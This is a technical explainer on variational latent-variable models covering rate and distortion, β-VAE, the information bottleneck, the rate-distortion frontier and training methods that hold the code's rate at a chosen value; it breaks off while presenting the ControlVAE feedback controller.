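# Limits on latent information in variational models: reconstruction against generalisation to new inputs

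## What is a variational latent-variable model, and what is its rate?

A variational latent-variable model is a pair of neural networks that learns to describe data through a short list of hidden numbers. One network turns an input, such as an image, into the list and adds random noise to the numbers. The other network rebuilds the input from the noisy list. The best-known example is the variational autoencoder (VAE). *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced it as a way to train both networks together. Engineers now use such models to compress images, generate new ones and control the intonation of synthetic speech.

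Training penalises the model for putting information into the list, and the engineer chooses how heavy the penalty is. A heavier penalty makes reconstructions blurrier. People commonly expect it also to improve the model's behaviour on inputs outside the training data, much as other forms of regularisation do. Whether it does depends on what the penalty limits and on which inputs count as new.

### Encoder, code, decoder and prior

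For example, Bozkurt, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Rate-Regularization and Generalization in VAEs*, generated 163,840 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, each showing one J-shaped tetromino (a Tetris piece made of four squares). The images differ only in the piece's rotation, colour, size, horizontal position and vertical position. Stored as pixels, an image takes 3,072 numbers, but five would be enough to redraw it. The models in the study had ten available for each image.

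Those ten numbers are the code, z. The *encoder*, q(z|x), does not assign one exact code to an image x. For each coordinate of the code it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, so every image gets a small Gaussian cloud of possible codes. The model then draws one code from the cloud:

z = μ + σ × ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise.

Writing the draw this way keeps the randomness in ε, outside the network, so ordinary gradient descent can still adjust μ and σ. The *decoder*, p(x|z), takes the sampled code and outputs a distribution over images, whose average serves as the reconstruction. The *prior*, p(z), is usually a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. Training pulls the encoder's distributions towards the prior. After training, we can generate a new image by drawing a code from the prior and decoding it.

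### The objective

Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability that the model gives to each real image. Computing it means summing over every code that could have produced the image, which is not feasible with a neural decoder. Kingma and Welling start from an identity that holds for any encoder:

log p(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

Here E averages over codes drawn from the encoder, and KL is a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is never negative. The last term compares the encoder's distribution over codes with the distribution of codes that could have produced x according to the decoder. We cannot compute that term, but it is a KL, so dropping it leaves a lower bound on log p(x). We can maximise this bound, called the evidence lower bound or ELBO, directly.

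Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, give the two remaining terms, averaged over the data, the names that information theory uses for them:

ELBO = −D − R

The *distortion* D is the average of −log p(x|z), the reconstruction loss. If the decoder's outputs are Gaussian with fixed variance, D is the squared error between image and reconstruction, up to a scale factor and an additive constant. The *rate* R is the average of KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), which measures how far the distribution q(z|x) for each image is from the prior p(z).

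The ELBO constrains only the sum of the rate and the reconstruction error, so models with the same sum can have very different codes. Alemi and colleagues showed this on a toy problem in which the true hidden variable shared 0.5 nats of information with the data (a nat is a unit of information, explained below). A flexible model trained on the ELBO matched the data distribution almost perfectly, but its rate was only 0.0002 nats because its decoder had learned to work without the code.

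Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *Beta-VAE*, put a single adjustable weight on the rate, so that training minimises

D + β R

With β = 1 this is the ELBO again. An extra nat of rate improves the objective only if it cuts the distortion by more than β nats. As β approaches zero, the clouds shrink to points and the model becomes an ordinary autoencoder. At very large β, every image gets the same cloud, so the code can't be used to tell images apart.

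Many current models set β close to zero. In latent diffusion models, where a second network learns to generate codes and the decoder turns them into pictures, *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) puts the usual β at around 10⁻⁶, small enough that the noise almost disappears. In *SpeeDiff* (2026), though, a weight of exactly zero preserved reconstruction but consistently made generated images worse. Too large a weight harmed both, and the best setting was 10⁻⁵. These weights do not carry over from one model to another, because each model weights its rate against a reconstruction loss with its own scale. For example, *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) used β = 150 for pictures of a single blurry dot. The rate has a fixed unit, so it is better for comparing models.

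### What a nat of rate buys

The KL divergence from q to p is the average, over samples from q, of ln(q/p). Ganguly and Earp (2021), in *An Introduction to Variational Inference*, explain it as the extra information needed, on average, to encode samples from one distribution with a scheme built for another. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats of information.

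For one Gaussian coordinate of the code and a standard Gaussian prior, the divergence has a closed form, which Kingma and Welling derive:

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If the encoder outputs μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 for an image, then μ² = 1, σ² = 0.25 and ln σ² = −1.386. The sum in the brackets is 1.636, so the KL divergence is 0.82 nats. Of this, 0.5 comes from moving the mean away from zero and 0.32 from narrowing the distribution. If the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1, its distribution is the same as the prior, so the sum is 0 + 1 − 1 − 0 and the KL divergence is zero. When the coordinates are independent, their KL divergences add up, and the average of this total over all images is the rate.

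Burgess and colleagues describe each latent coordinate as a noisy channel. To send information through it, the encoder has to spread the means of different images apart or shrink the noise around them, and both raise the KL term. They also tested which features a model encodes as its permitted KL grows, using images of white shapes on a black background. They trained a simplified model that received the true position, size, shape and rotation instead of the image, and raised its permitted KL from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. At 3.1 nats the reconstructions got only the position right. Size was also correct by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. The order follows from the pixel-wise loss, because a shape drawn in the wrong place gets nearly all its pixels wrong, while a slightly wrong angle affects only a few.

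### The rate is not quite the information

The rate is an upper bound on the information the latent variable carries about the image, so a rate of 20 nats means at most 20 nats of information, and possibly far less.

Let q(z) be the *aggregate posterior*, the distribution of codes that results from pooling the clouds of all the images. The rate is the average of ln[q(z|x)/p(z)]. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm splits it in two:

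ln[q(z|x)/p(z)] = ln[q(z|x)/q(z)] + ln[q(z)/p(z)]

Averaged over images and codes, the first piece is the mutual information I(X;Z), which measures how much the code reveals about which image produced it. The second piece is the KL divergence from the aggregate posterior to the prior, or *aggregate KL* for short. Hence

R = I(X;Z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Because the aggregate KL cannot be negative, keeping the rate below some value also keeps the information below it. However, limiting the information does not limit the rate. For example, an encoder that ignores its input and outputs μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 for every image has the rate of 0.82 nats worked out above, and all of it is aggregate KL because the code carries no information about the image.

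Hoffman and Johnson (2016) derived the split in *ELBO surgery* and measured both parts on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. All values are in nats.

| Coordinates in the code | Rate | Mutual information | Aggregate KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

With two coordinates, nearly all of the rate is information, but with twenty, almost half of it is mismatch with the prior. Going from ten to twenty coordinates added a nat of rate and no information, because the mutual information had already reached its maximum. Identifying one image out of N equally likely ones takes ln N nats, which is 11.0 for 60,000 images, so the mutual information can't increase once the code identifies its training image.

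A tighter limit on the rate can therefore act in two ways: it can remove information from the code, or it can push the pooled codes into the shape of the prior. If a model gets better or worse under a tighter limit, the rate alone does not show which of the two was responsible. Changing the prior can even lower the rate while leaving the code untouched, since the prior appears only in the aggregate KL. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) relies on this: once the encoder and decoder are fixed, learning the prior comes down to fitting the aggregate posterior. A similar split holds when the prior depends on a known condition such as a class label. The rate is then the information the code adds *within* each condition plus a prior mismatch averaged over conditions, as *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) proves. (The term "information bottleneck" refers to the wider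 theory of squeezing data through a limited code.)

### Capacity of the code and size of the network

The word "capacity" has two meanings in this literature. Bozkurt and colleagues use "network capacity" to mean the depth of the encoder and decoder, and compare networks of one and three layers. Burgess and colleagues use "capacity" to mean the amount of information, in nats, that the code may carry. The two are independent, so even a very deep network can have a code limited to 5 nats.

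The number of coordinates is also distinct from the rate. A single continuous coordinate can carry a lot of information if its noise is small enough, and each further halving of a small σ adds about 0.69 nats to the rate. In *Effective Use of Variational Embedding Capacity in Expressive End-to-End Speech Synthesis*, Battenberg, Mariooryad and colleagues (2019) distinguish the two by using "structural capacity" for what the encoder's architecture could carry. They imposed limits in nats on codes of different lengths, using a training method that adjusts β automatically. Reconstruction stopped improving once the code was long enough, and the level at which it stopped depended on the limit. They then used 128 coordinates throughout and varied only the limit. From here on, "capacity limit" means a limit on the rate of the code.

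### Four kinds of novelty

"Generalisation" covers several different tests in work on these models, and a model can pass one and fail another.

The mildest kind of new input is an *unseen input*, another image from the same source as the training data. Bozkurt and colleagues test this by randomly splitting the tetrominoes into two halves of about 82,000 images, training on one, and counting low distortion on the other as success. This test is easy because, with so many images, most test images closely resemble one in the training half. Training on fewer images spread over the same range makes it harder. One could instead score the probability that the model assigns to test images, which suits a model meant for generating data. But for β below 1, the training objective is no longer a lower bound on that probability, so reconstruction is the more natural score for comparing values of β.

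An *unseen combination* is a set of factor values that each occur in training, but never all together. For example, training may include red pieces and pieces in the top left corner, but no red piece in that corner. Bozkurt and colleagues built such a test by laying a five-dimensional checkerboard over the factors and training on the squares of one colour. Every individual value then occurs in training, and each test image has training neighbours that differ from it in only one factor. Success again means low distortion, in this case on the withheld squares. If the code is used for a further task, success also includes good performance on that task with new combinations.

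When a *code is reused in a new context*, distortion can't be used as a score because there is no original to compare the output with. The speech model of Battenberg and colleagues has a decoder that takes a text and a speaker as well as the code. The code comes from a reference recording and captures its prosody, meaning intonation, stress and rhythm, so a user can combine it with a different sentence or a different voice. The researchers asked listeners how closely the prosody matched the reference and how natural the speech sounded, and used a classifier to check whether the voice was still the target speaker's. A code has to do well on all three measures, since one that also carries the reference speaker's voice may sound very like the reference but not like the target speaker. The same problem arises when a code for an action is inferred from video of one scene and applied in another.

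Finally, there are *codes the decoder was not trained on*. A draw from the prior can land outside the cloud of every training image, and so can a point halfway between two codes or the output of a separate code-generating network. Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, call these regions "holes" and note that the ELBO leaves the decoder completely unconstrained there. It could output half a tetromino, or two overlapping ones, without increasing the training loss. The decoder succeeds on such codes if its output could pass for real data and, when someone has changed the code on purpose, the output changes as intended. Low distortion on test images is weak evidence of either, because the encoder produces the codes for those images and may never place one in a hole.

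## Why is a limit on the rate called an information bottleneck?

The name predates the VAE and comes from *The information bottleneck method*, in which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) asked how to compress a signal when only part of it matters. For example, a speech recording holds orders of magnitude more information than a transcript of its words. Someone who needs only the words can therefore compress the recording heavily without losing anything they need, but recognising the speaker requires a different summary.

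Rate-distortion theory, the classical theory of lossy compression, gives the lowest rate at which the average distortion stays below a chosen level. The measure of distortion has to be chosen beforehand, and Tishby and colleagues point out that this amounts to choosing which features to keep. Squared error on a sound wave, for example, takes no account of whether an error changes a word.

Their solution is to name a second variable, Y, that stands for whatever matters, such as the transcript or the speaker's identity. The code should keep what the input X reveals about Y and discard the rest of X. With the weight β placed as in the rest of this subject, the objective is to maximise

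I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)

The encoder receives only X, so all the decoder's information about Y has to pass through the code. The code is therefore the bottleneck, and a larger β makes it narrower. Tishby and colleagues put their multiplier on the other term, so their β is the reciprocal of this one and a larger value means less compression. This can cause confusion when comparing papers. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) explains the difference.

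We can rarely compute either mutual information for a neural network. The variational form, from *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), replaces both with bounds. A decoder that predicts Y from the code gives a lower bound on I(Z;Y), and the rate is an upper bound on I(X;Z). Training then minimises

E[−log p(y|z)] + β R

This is the β-VAE objective, D + βR, except that the decoder predicts Y where a VAE's decoder rebuilds X.

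### When the target is the input itself

When Y is a label, the code can drop much of the information about X and still predict Y just as well. Ten equally common digits, for example, take ln 10 = 2.3 nats to tell apart, so a code for classifying them can discard slant, stroke width and everything else above 2.3 nats. An autoencoder is the special case Y = X. Its code has to rebuild the image, including slant and stroke width, so every nat removed from the code raises the lowest distortion any decoder could reach.

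To see by how much, let H be the entropy of the data, the total information in an average input. The mutual information is what remains of H after subtracting the uncertainty about the input that is left once we know the code:

I(X;Z) = H − H(X|Z)

The best possible decoder would output the true distribution of inputs for each code, q(x|z), and its distortion would be exactly H(X|Z). Any other decoder pays extra for being wrong:

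D = H(X|Z) + average KL(q(x|z) ‖ p(x|z))

The KL term cannot be negative, so D is at least H − I(X;Z). One nat less information raises this floor by one nat. Together with the upper bound from the previous section, this gives the inequality at the centre of the analysis by Alemi and colleagues:

H − D ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R

Adding up the two gaps shows what the sum in the ELBO consists of:

D + R = H + decoder error + aggregate KL

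Here "decoder error" is the average KL in the equation for D. A real model usually sits above the floor, so it may be possible to lower its rate without raising distortion, by removing aggregate KL and keeping the information the same. But reducing the information necessarily raises the minimum distortion.

When Y = X, the exact objective becomes (1 − β) I(X;Z), so the best code keeps everything when β is below 1 and nothing when β is above 1. No value of β selects a partial code. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, prove that the same problem arises whenever the input determines a discrete Y, as in most classification datasets. The best achievable I(Z;Y) then rises in a straight line with I(X;Z) until it reaches H(Y), after which it is flat. Every β strictly between 0 and 1 selects the point where the line flattens.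 The straight part also contains useless codes, such as one that copies Y with some probability and otherwise outputs a fixed value, so a code can be optimal on the bottleneck objective without being interesting.

VAEs do learn partial codes in practice, because their networks are less flexible than the exact objective requires. For instance, a decoder with Gaussian outputs of fixed variance can't represent an arbitrary q(x|z). Its distortion may rise by much more than one nat when the code loses a nat of important detail, and by much less when the detail is minor, so β can affect which details the code keeps.

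### The rate-distortion plane

Alemi and colleagues plot each trained model as a point, with its rate on the horizontal axis and its distortion on the vertical axis. No model can lie below the line D = H − R. The upper left end of the line, where the rate is zero and the distortion is H, is what they call the autodecoding limit. There the decoder models the data perfectly without using the code. The lower right end is the autoencoding limit, where the rate is H and the reconstruction is perfect.

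A given family of networks generally can't reach the line, and its best points form a curve above it, called the frontier. Minimising D + βR picks the point where the frontier has slope −β, so a small increase in the rate there reduces the distortion by β times that increase. Large values of β select the steep left part of the curve, where the first few nats reduce the distortion a lot, and small values select the flat right part.

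The ordinary ELBO is a poor measure of how much information the code carries, because the line has slope −1 and all its points have the same D + R. If the networks are flexible enough to reach the line, the objective at β = 1 is therefore the same for a model that ignores its code as for one that reconstructs perfectly. The toy model described earlier is an example of the first kind, with a rate that fell to 0.0002 nats. When Alemi and colleagues trained the same model to reach a target rate of 0.5 nats, it reached 0.4999 nats. Its codes formed two clusters with about 70% and 30% of the probability, matching the hidden variable that had generated the data.

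They then mapped the plane for black-and-white MNIST digits. They combined two encoders, two decoders and three priors into twelve architectures and trained 209 models with β between 0.1 and 10. The lowest sum D + R, which corresponds to the best ELBO, was 80.2 nats, and this puts an upper limit on the entropy of the data. The model that reached it had a rate of zero, so it made no use of its code.

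Four runs of a single architecture show the effect of β. Its powerful decoder predicts each pixel from those already drawn. All values except β are in nats.

| β | Rate | Distortion | Sum | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Good digits, unrelated to the input |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Right digit and stroke width, details differ |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | Right digit in the right style |
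| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly pixel-perfect |

Between β = 1.0 and β = 1.1 the code lost all of its 6.2 nats, while the sum changed by only 0.3. This is expected when the frontier is nearly straight, because a tiny change in slope then moves the solution a long way along it. At β = 1.10 the model reconstructed an 8 as a 3, but new digits generated from the prior looked good. At β = 0.1 the reconstructions were excellent, but the generated digits were very poor.

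The sum at β = 0.1 is about twice the best value, so this model is far above the line. All the architectures did badly at high rates. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to priors too simple to match the pooled codes. In the terms used above, much of the excess is aggregate KL. The decoder mattered mainly at low rates, where the simple decoders failed. Above about 22 nats, simple and powerful decoders had nearly the same frontier.

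The pattern was similar on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The best sum was 90.37 nats, from a model with a rate of 0.77 nats. Fourteen models had sums below 91.2 nats, with rates from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats. These models would look equivalent if compared by ELBO alone, although some of their codes carried almost no information.

### Three directions, one budget

For Gaussian data and linear networks we can calculate the frontier exactly. Suppose the data vary along three independent directions with variances 4, 1 and 0.25, and the decoder's outputs have a noise variance of v = 0.1. Let s be the variance of a direction and d the average squared error that remains in it after reconstruction. The distortion is then d/(2v) plus a constant. Rate-distortion theory gives the lowest rate that achieves an error of d, which is ½ ln(s/d). For each direction, training therefore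 minimises

d/(2v) + β × ½ ln(s/d)

The first term rises with d and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/(2v) = β/(2d), so d = βv. If βv is larger than s, sending information about that direction isn't worth the price. The decoder outputs the average value and the error is simply s. Hence

d = min(βv, s), rate = ½ ln(s/d)

| Variance of direction | Error at β = 1 | Rate at β = 1 | Error at β = 5 | Rate at β = 5 |
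|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.84 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total | 0.30 | 3.45 | 1.25 | 1.39 |

Raising β from 1 to 5 lowers the rate by 2.07 nats. The squared error rises by 0.95, and dividing by 2v gives a 4.75-nat increase in distortion. On average, distortion rises by 2.3 nats for each nat of rate removed. This average lies between the slopes of 1 and 5 at the two ends of this range, as it must given the shape of the frontier.

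The tighter limit took 0.80 nats from each of the two strong directions and removed the weak one entirely, rather than reducing all three in proportion. A direction drops out when β reaches s/v, which happens at β = 2.5 for the weakest, 10 for the next and 40 for the strongest, when the code becomes empty. β and v affect the code only through their product, so a model with β = 1 and v = 0.5 would learn the same code as the one with β = 5 and v = 0.1.

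A linear VAE reaches this optimum. Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give its solution for v = 1 in *Multi-Rate VAE*. The decoder uses the directions of greatest variance in the data, and the squared gain on each is s − β, or zero if that is negative. For general v, the squared gain is s − βv. In the example, the squared gains fall from 3.9, 0.9 and 0.15 at β = 1 to 3.5, 0.5 and 0 at β = 5. The pooled codes match the prior exactly, so all of the rate is information. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (2023) finds a similar threshold for linear VAEs on high-dimensional data, where a direction collapses once β exceeds the sum of its signal and noise variances.

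### What a limited code keeps

The third direction disappeared from the code because it varies little, regardless of whether it is useful. If a later task depends on that direction alone, the 1.39 nats in the code at β = 5 are useless for the task. At β = 1, the third direction took up only 0.46 nats. An information bottleneck trained to predict the task's labels would have kept the third direction and dropped the two strong ones.

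Something similar happens with images. When Burgess and colleagues gradually raised the permitted rate in the experiment described earlier, the reconstructions regained position first, then size, shape and rotation. The model multiplied each true factor by a learned scale and added noise of a learned strength, which together determined how precisely it transmitted each factor. A penalty on departures from the target rate kept the actual rate close to it.

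Below 5 nats, the model encoded only horizontal and vertical position, with equal information about each. It began to encode size at around 6 nats. Burgess and colleagues explain this order by diminishing returns. Each additional nat about position reduces the pixel loss by less, until a nat about size would reduce it more. The factors therefore enter one after another, like the directions in the Gaussian example, although here a list of variances does not give the thresholds.

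The dataset contains only squares, ellipses and hearts, so naming the right shape takes ln 3 = 1.1 nats. The code had enough capacity for this from very early on, but even at 7.3 nats, several times what was needed, the reconstructions did not show the correct shape. Under the limit, the code kept the information that most reduced pixel error. Such a code would be little help to a system that had to tell hearts from squares.

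Because the model received the true factors, this experiment tests what the pixel loss rewards, but not whether an encoder could find the factors in an image. Burgess and colleagues also trained a full VAE on coloured versions of the shapes while gradually relaxing the limit. The VAE had ten coordinates, and those with the highest rates followed vertical and horizontal position. The coordinates for size, shape and rotation came next, along with three for colour, and the last two carried almost no information. The ranking by rate was therefore much the same when the encoder had to work from pixels.

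### Does beta change the features or only their precision?

In the Gaussian example, β changed the gains but not the directions. If that were true in general, one could learn the features once and adjust only their gains when the limit changes. In *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, Tavakoli and Bose (2026) examine how far this holds for the original bottleneck, where the code predicts a separate target Y.

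For jointly Gaussian X and Y it holds exactly. The optimal code is a fixed linear map of the input, followed by one gain per direction and added noise. This solution is due to earlier work by Chechik and colleagues, as Tavakoli and Bose acknowledge. If ρ is the correlation between a direction and its counterpart in the target, the squared gain, written with β as the weight on the rate, is

(ρ²/β − 1) / (1 − ρ²)

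or zero when β is at least ρ². With ρ = 0.9, for example, the squared gain is 16.1 at β = 0.2 and 3.3 at β = 0.5, and the direction drops out at β = 0.81. The variance of the direction does not appear in the formula. A direction that hardly varies comes first if it predicts Y best, whereas the VAE ranks directions by variance because its target is the input.

Outside the Gaussian case, Tavakoli and Bose consider a representation F(X) that is trained without a limit on the rate and then frozen. Only the decoder and a small compressor applied to F(X) may depend on β. Whether this loses anything depends on the deficit ε = I(X;Y|F(X)), the information about Y that is in the input but missing from F(X). If ε is zero, the best code built on F(X) is as good as the best code built on X, for every β. If the input takes finitely many values, the largest loss over all β is at least ε, so avoiding loss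 at every β also requires ε to be zero. For a finite set of labels, they prove an upper bound on the loss, but it is loose. On three of their four image datasets, estimated deficits of 0.009 to 0.025 nats gave bounds of 0.39 to 0.59 nats.

A sufficient F(X) is also not enough if the compressor adds the wrong kind of noise. In the paper's counterexample, the input is two random signs, and Y is their product, flipped with probability 0.1. The product contains everything the input reveals about Y, so ε is zero. The best compressor flips the product at random. A compressor that adds Gaussian noise, as VAEs do, falls short of the optimum for every β between 0 and 0.64.

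In their experiments, the frozen part was an ordinary image classifier, and the compressor received its ten class probabilities. They compared this with networks trained from scratch at each of eight values of β, from 0.005 to 0.5, on two sets of digits and two sets of object photographs. With a separate classifier for each dataset, the frozen version averaged 65.6% accuracy, and the networks trained from scratch averaged 57.3%. Most of the difference came from strong compression. At β = 0.5, the codes of the networks trained from scratch carried almost no information, and these networks scored 27.7%, while the frozen version scored 47.5%. But at equal rates above about 3 nats, the networks trained from scratch predicted the labels with lower loss. The frozen version did better at a given β largely because its rate did not collapse, so its higher accuracy is weak evidence that its features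 were better.

The theorem is less useful for training a VAE. When Y = X, a deficit of zero means that F(X) determines the input, and ten class probabilities are far from enough to do that. The closest evidence for reconstruction comes from Bae and colleagues, who extended the Gaussian solution to deep VAEs. They trained one network in which β sets a gain on every unit in every layer, drawing β at random between 0.01 and 10 during training. On five image datasets and one text dataset, its rate-distortion curve was about as good as that of VAEs trained separately for each β, and on three of the six it was better. One set of weights can therefore work across a wide range of limits. However, the gains can switch off units anywhere in the network, so the features that reach the code may still change with β.

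## How is the rate held at a chosen value?

Choosing β fixes the slope at the point on the frontier where training stops, but doesn't directly set the rate. To get a 20-nat code, one can try values of β until one gives that rate, or use a method that measures the rate and corrects it during training. These methods hold different quantities fixed, so they react differently when the data or the network changes.

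### A fixed beta

A constant β does not guarantee a particular rate. In *ControlVAE*, Shao, Yao and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary VAEs (β = 1) on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the rate settled at 170 nats. In an extended paper, also titled *ControlVAE*, Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2020) used the same β and got 127 nats on CelebA and 118 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects. Battenberg and colleagues found that the rate at a fixed β also changed with the number of coordinates in the code, whereas a limit set in nats kept it constant.

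The effect of β can also be abrupt. Rezende and Viola raised β gradually in a simulation on a small set of points. At critical values, the reconstructions of neighbouring clusters merged, and the reconstruction error suddenly began to rise at a different pace.

A further complication is the decoder's noise variance v. As the Gaussian example showed, the code depends only on the product βv, so a value of β means little unless the paper also gives v. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Beta-Sigma VAE*, point out that many papers leave it out. The reported likelihood then depends on which variance the researcher plugs in afterwards, and the same trained weights can get very different scores. Their remedy is to set the variance to the squared error e² between input and reconstruction, which is the value that maximises the likelihood. For each pixel, the reconstruction term becomes

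½ (ln 2πe² + 1)

and β stays as a separate weight on the rate.

In the three-direction Gaussian example, v = 0.1 and β = 5 gave a rate of 1.386 nats and a total squared error of 1.25. If the model learns a single v instead, v settles at the average squared error per direction, 1.25/3 = 0.417, and β = 1.2 gives the same code.

Kim and Lee trained both kinds of model on CelebA and MNIST with β from 0.01 to 100, five times each. With the variance separated out, β = 1 gave the best likelihood on both datasets, as expected, because the objective is then the ELBO. The best generated images came at β = 10. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Raising β from 1 to 10 reduced the FID from 90.8 to 73.7 on CelebA and from 59.2 to 38.4 on MNIST. The best constant-variance models had FIDs of 126.4 on CelebA and 163.6 on MNIST. Separating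 out v therefore makes β easier to interpret, but the rate is still an outcome that has to be measured.

### A penalty for missing the target

Burgess and colleagues put the desired rate C into the objective:

D + γ |R − C|

They chose γ = 1000 as large enough to keep the rate close to C throughout. They raised C linearly from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps for the images of simple shapes, and raised it to 50 nats for CelebA.

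The penalty brings the rate down to C only if γ is larger than the steepness of the frontier at C, because the penalty acts like an ordinary weight β = γ while the rate is above C. In the Gaussian example, the steepness at C = 1.386 nats is 5, so any γ above 5 gives a rate of exactly 1.386, while γ = 1 would leave it at 3.45, just as β = 1 does. The frontier is steepest at low rates. In this example its steepness reaches 40 where the code becomes empty, so a schedule that starts from C = 0 needs a much larger γ at the beginning than at the end.

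When the rate is below C, the penalty rewards every additional nat, whether or not the decoder can use it. Informative nats are the better way to reach C as long as they still reduce the distortion. If the decoder can't use any more, the penalty still rewards extra aggregate KL, which carries no information.

In exact optimisation, raising γ above the threshold would not worsen the reconstruction, because the best solution would still be the lowest distortion at rate C. In practice, the gradient of the penalty flips between +γ and −γ as the measured rate fluctuates around C, and a large γ can make it much larger than the gradient of the distortion. The extended ControlVAE paper compared three methods on CIFAR-10 with the same target rate of 145 nats. The penalty, with a weight of 30, reached an ELBO of −388.8, against −366.9 for a Lagrange multiplier and −365.2 for a feedback controller.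 Because the rate was nearly the same in all three, most of that difference must come from distortion.

### A multiplier that adjusts itself

Battenberg and colleagues wanted a limit that needs no tuning by hand, and in their speech model, Capacitron, they made β a trainable quantity. The objective is

min over the network, max over β ≥ 0, of D + β (R − C)

The network's parameters move to reduce this expression, while β moves to increase it. If the rate is above C, the bracket is positive and β rises, which makes each nat more expensive. If the rate is below C, β falls. The simplest update is

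new β = old β + step size × (R − C)

The trace below shows the updates in the Gaussian example with C = 1.386 nats and a step size of 1, starting from β = 1. It assumes that the network reaches its optimum between updates.

| Update | β | Rate (nats) | Rate − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 3.45 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 1.73 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 3.90 | 1.64 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 4.79 | 1.43 | 0.04 |
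| Limit | 5.00 | 1.386 | 0 |

The first update makes most of the adjustment, carrying β past 2.5, where the weakest direction drops out. From then on the rate is ln(20/β). Near β = 5, raising β by one unit lowers the rate by 0.2 nats, so each update closes about a fifth of the remaining gap. A larger step size, up to 5, would close it faster. With a step size above 5, β overshoots and swings from one side of the target to the other, and with a step size above 10 the swings grow.

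A real network is far from its optimum after each step, so β has to move slowly. Battenberg and colleagues updated the network and β at the same time, using separate optimisers. For the network they used Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, for 300,000 steps, with a learning rate that fell from 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 200,000. For β, which started at 1, they used plain gradient ascent with a momentum of 0.9 and a fixed learning rate of 10⁻⁵. At that setting, a steady excess of 100 nats raises β by about 0.004 per update, but an excess of 1 nat raises it by only 0.00004, so small errors can last much longer than large ones.

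To keep β from going negative, the method computes it as ln(1 + eᵘ), the softplus function, and trains u, which may take any value. This makes C an upper limit on the rate. If β could go negative, the objective would reward extra rate, as the Burgess penalty does, and the model would have to raise its rate to C. Because β stays at or above zero, a rate below C can at most shrink the penalty on information towards zero.

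The rate usually reaches the limit C, because a little more precision nearly always reduces the distortion a little. If we set C = 5 nats in the Gaussian example, β falls to 0.36 and the rate rises to 5. The multiplier β replaces the ELBO's weight of 1 on the rate, so if C is above the rate of an ordinary VAE, the code can carry more information than that VAE's code does.

### Holding the error instead of the rate

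Rezende and Viola turned the constraint around. Their algorithm, GECO, minimises the rate subject to a limit on the reconstruction error:

minimise R subject to E[‖x − g(z)‖²] ≤ κ²

Here g(z) is the reconstruction and κ is the tolerance that the user chooses. The multiplier λ now weights the error, so it acts as 1/β, up to a factor that depends on v. It starts at 1, and each update multiplies it by exp(step size × excess error), with a small step size, which keeps it positive. To smooth out differences between batches, the algorithm uses a moving average of the excess error, with a weight of 0.99 on the old value.

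Training then has two phases. At first the error is too high, λ is large relative to the rate, and the model learns to reconstruct. Once the error is within tolerance, λ falls and the model compresses the code for as long as it can keep the error within tolerance. In one run on rotated digits, the second phase began after about 10,000 steps.

The practical argument for GECO is that people can judge an acceptable reconstruction more easily than an acceptable number of nats. Many models also reconstruct more accurately than anyone could see, which makes the rate much higher. On CIFAR-10, Rezende and Viola first trained a model on the ELBO until it converged at a mean squared error of 0.00029, where its reconstructions looked perfect. They then trained the same network with GECO to the same error, and its rate was lower. The constraint can also use measures other than pixel error, and they tried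 limits on the error in a classifier's features and on how well a classifier recognises the reconstructed digit.

GECO and a rate limit can pick the same code. In the Gaussian example, κ² = 1.25 gives a rate of 1.386 nats. If the variance of the strongest direction then doubles from 4 to 8, GECO keeps the error at 1.25 and lets the rate rise to 1.73 nats, while a rate limit keeps the rate at 1.386 nats and lets the error rise to 1.66. An experiment on how much information a code should carry therefore needs the rate limit, because GECO raises the rate when the data are harder to reconstruct. GECO also depends on a sensible tolerance. If the network cannot reach κ, λ grows without bound, and if κ² is above the total variance of the data (5.25 in the original example), an empty code already satisfies the constraint.

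### Feedback controllers

A thermostat faces much the same task as a rate limit: it has to find the heating power that holds a room at a set temperature. Engineers often solve it with a proportional-integral controller, which reacts both to the current error and to the sum of past errors. The original ControlVAE paper applies this to β. With e(t) = C − R(t), the shortfall in the rate at step t,

β(t) = K_p / (1 + exp(e(t))) − K_i × (sum of e up to t) + β_min

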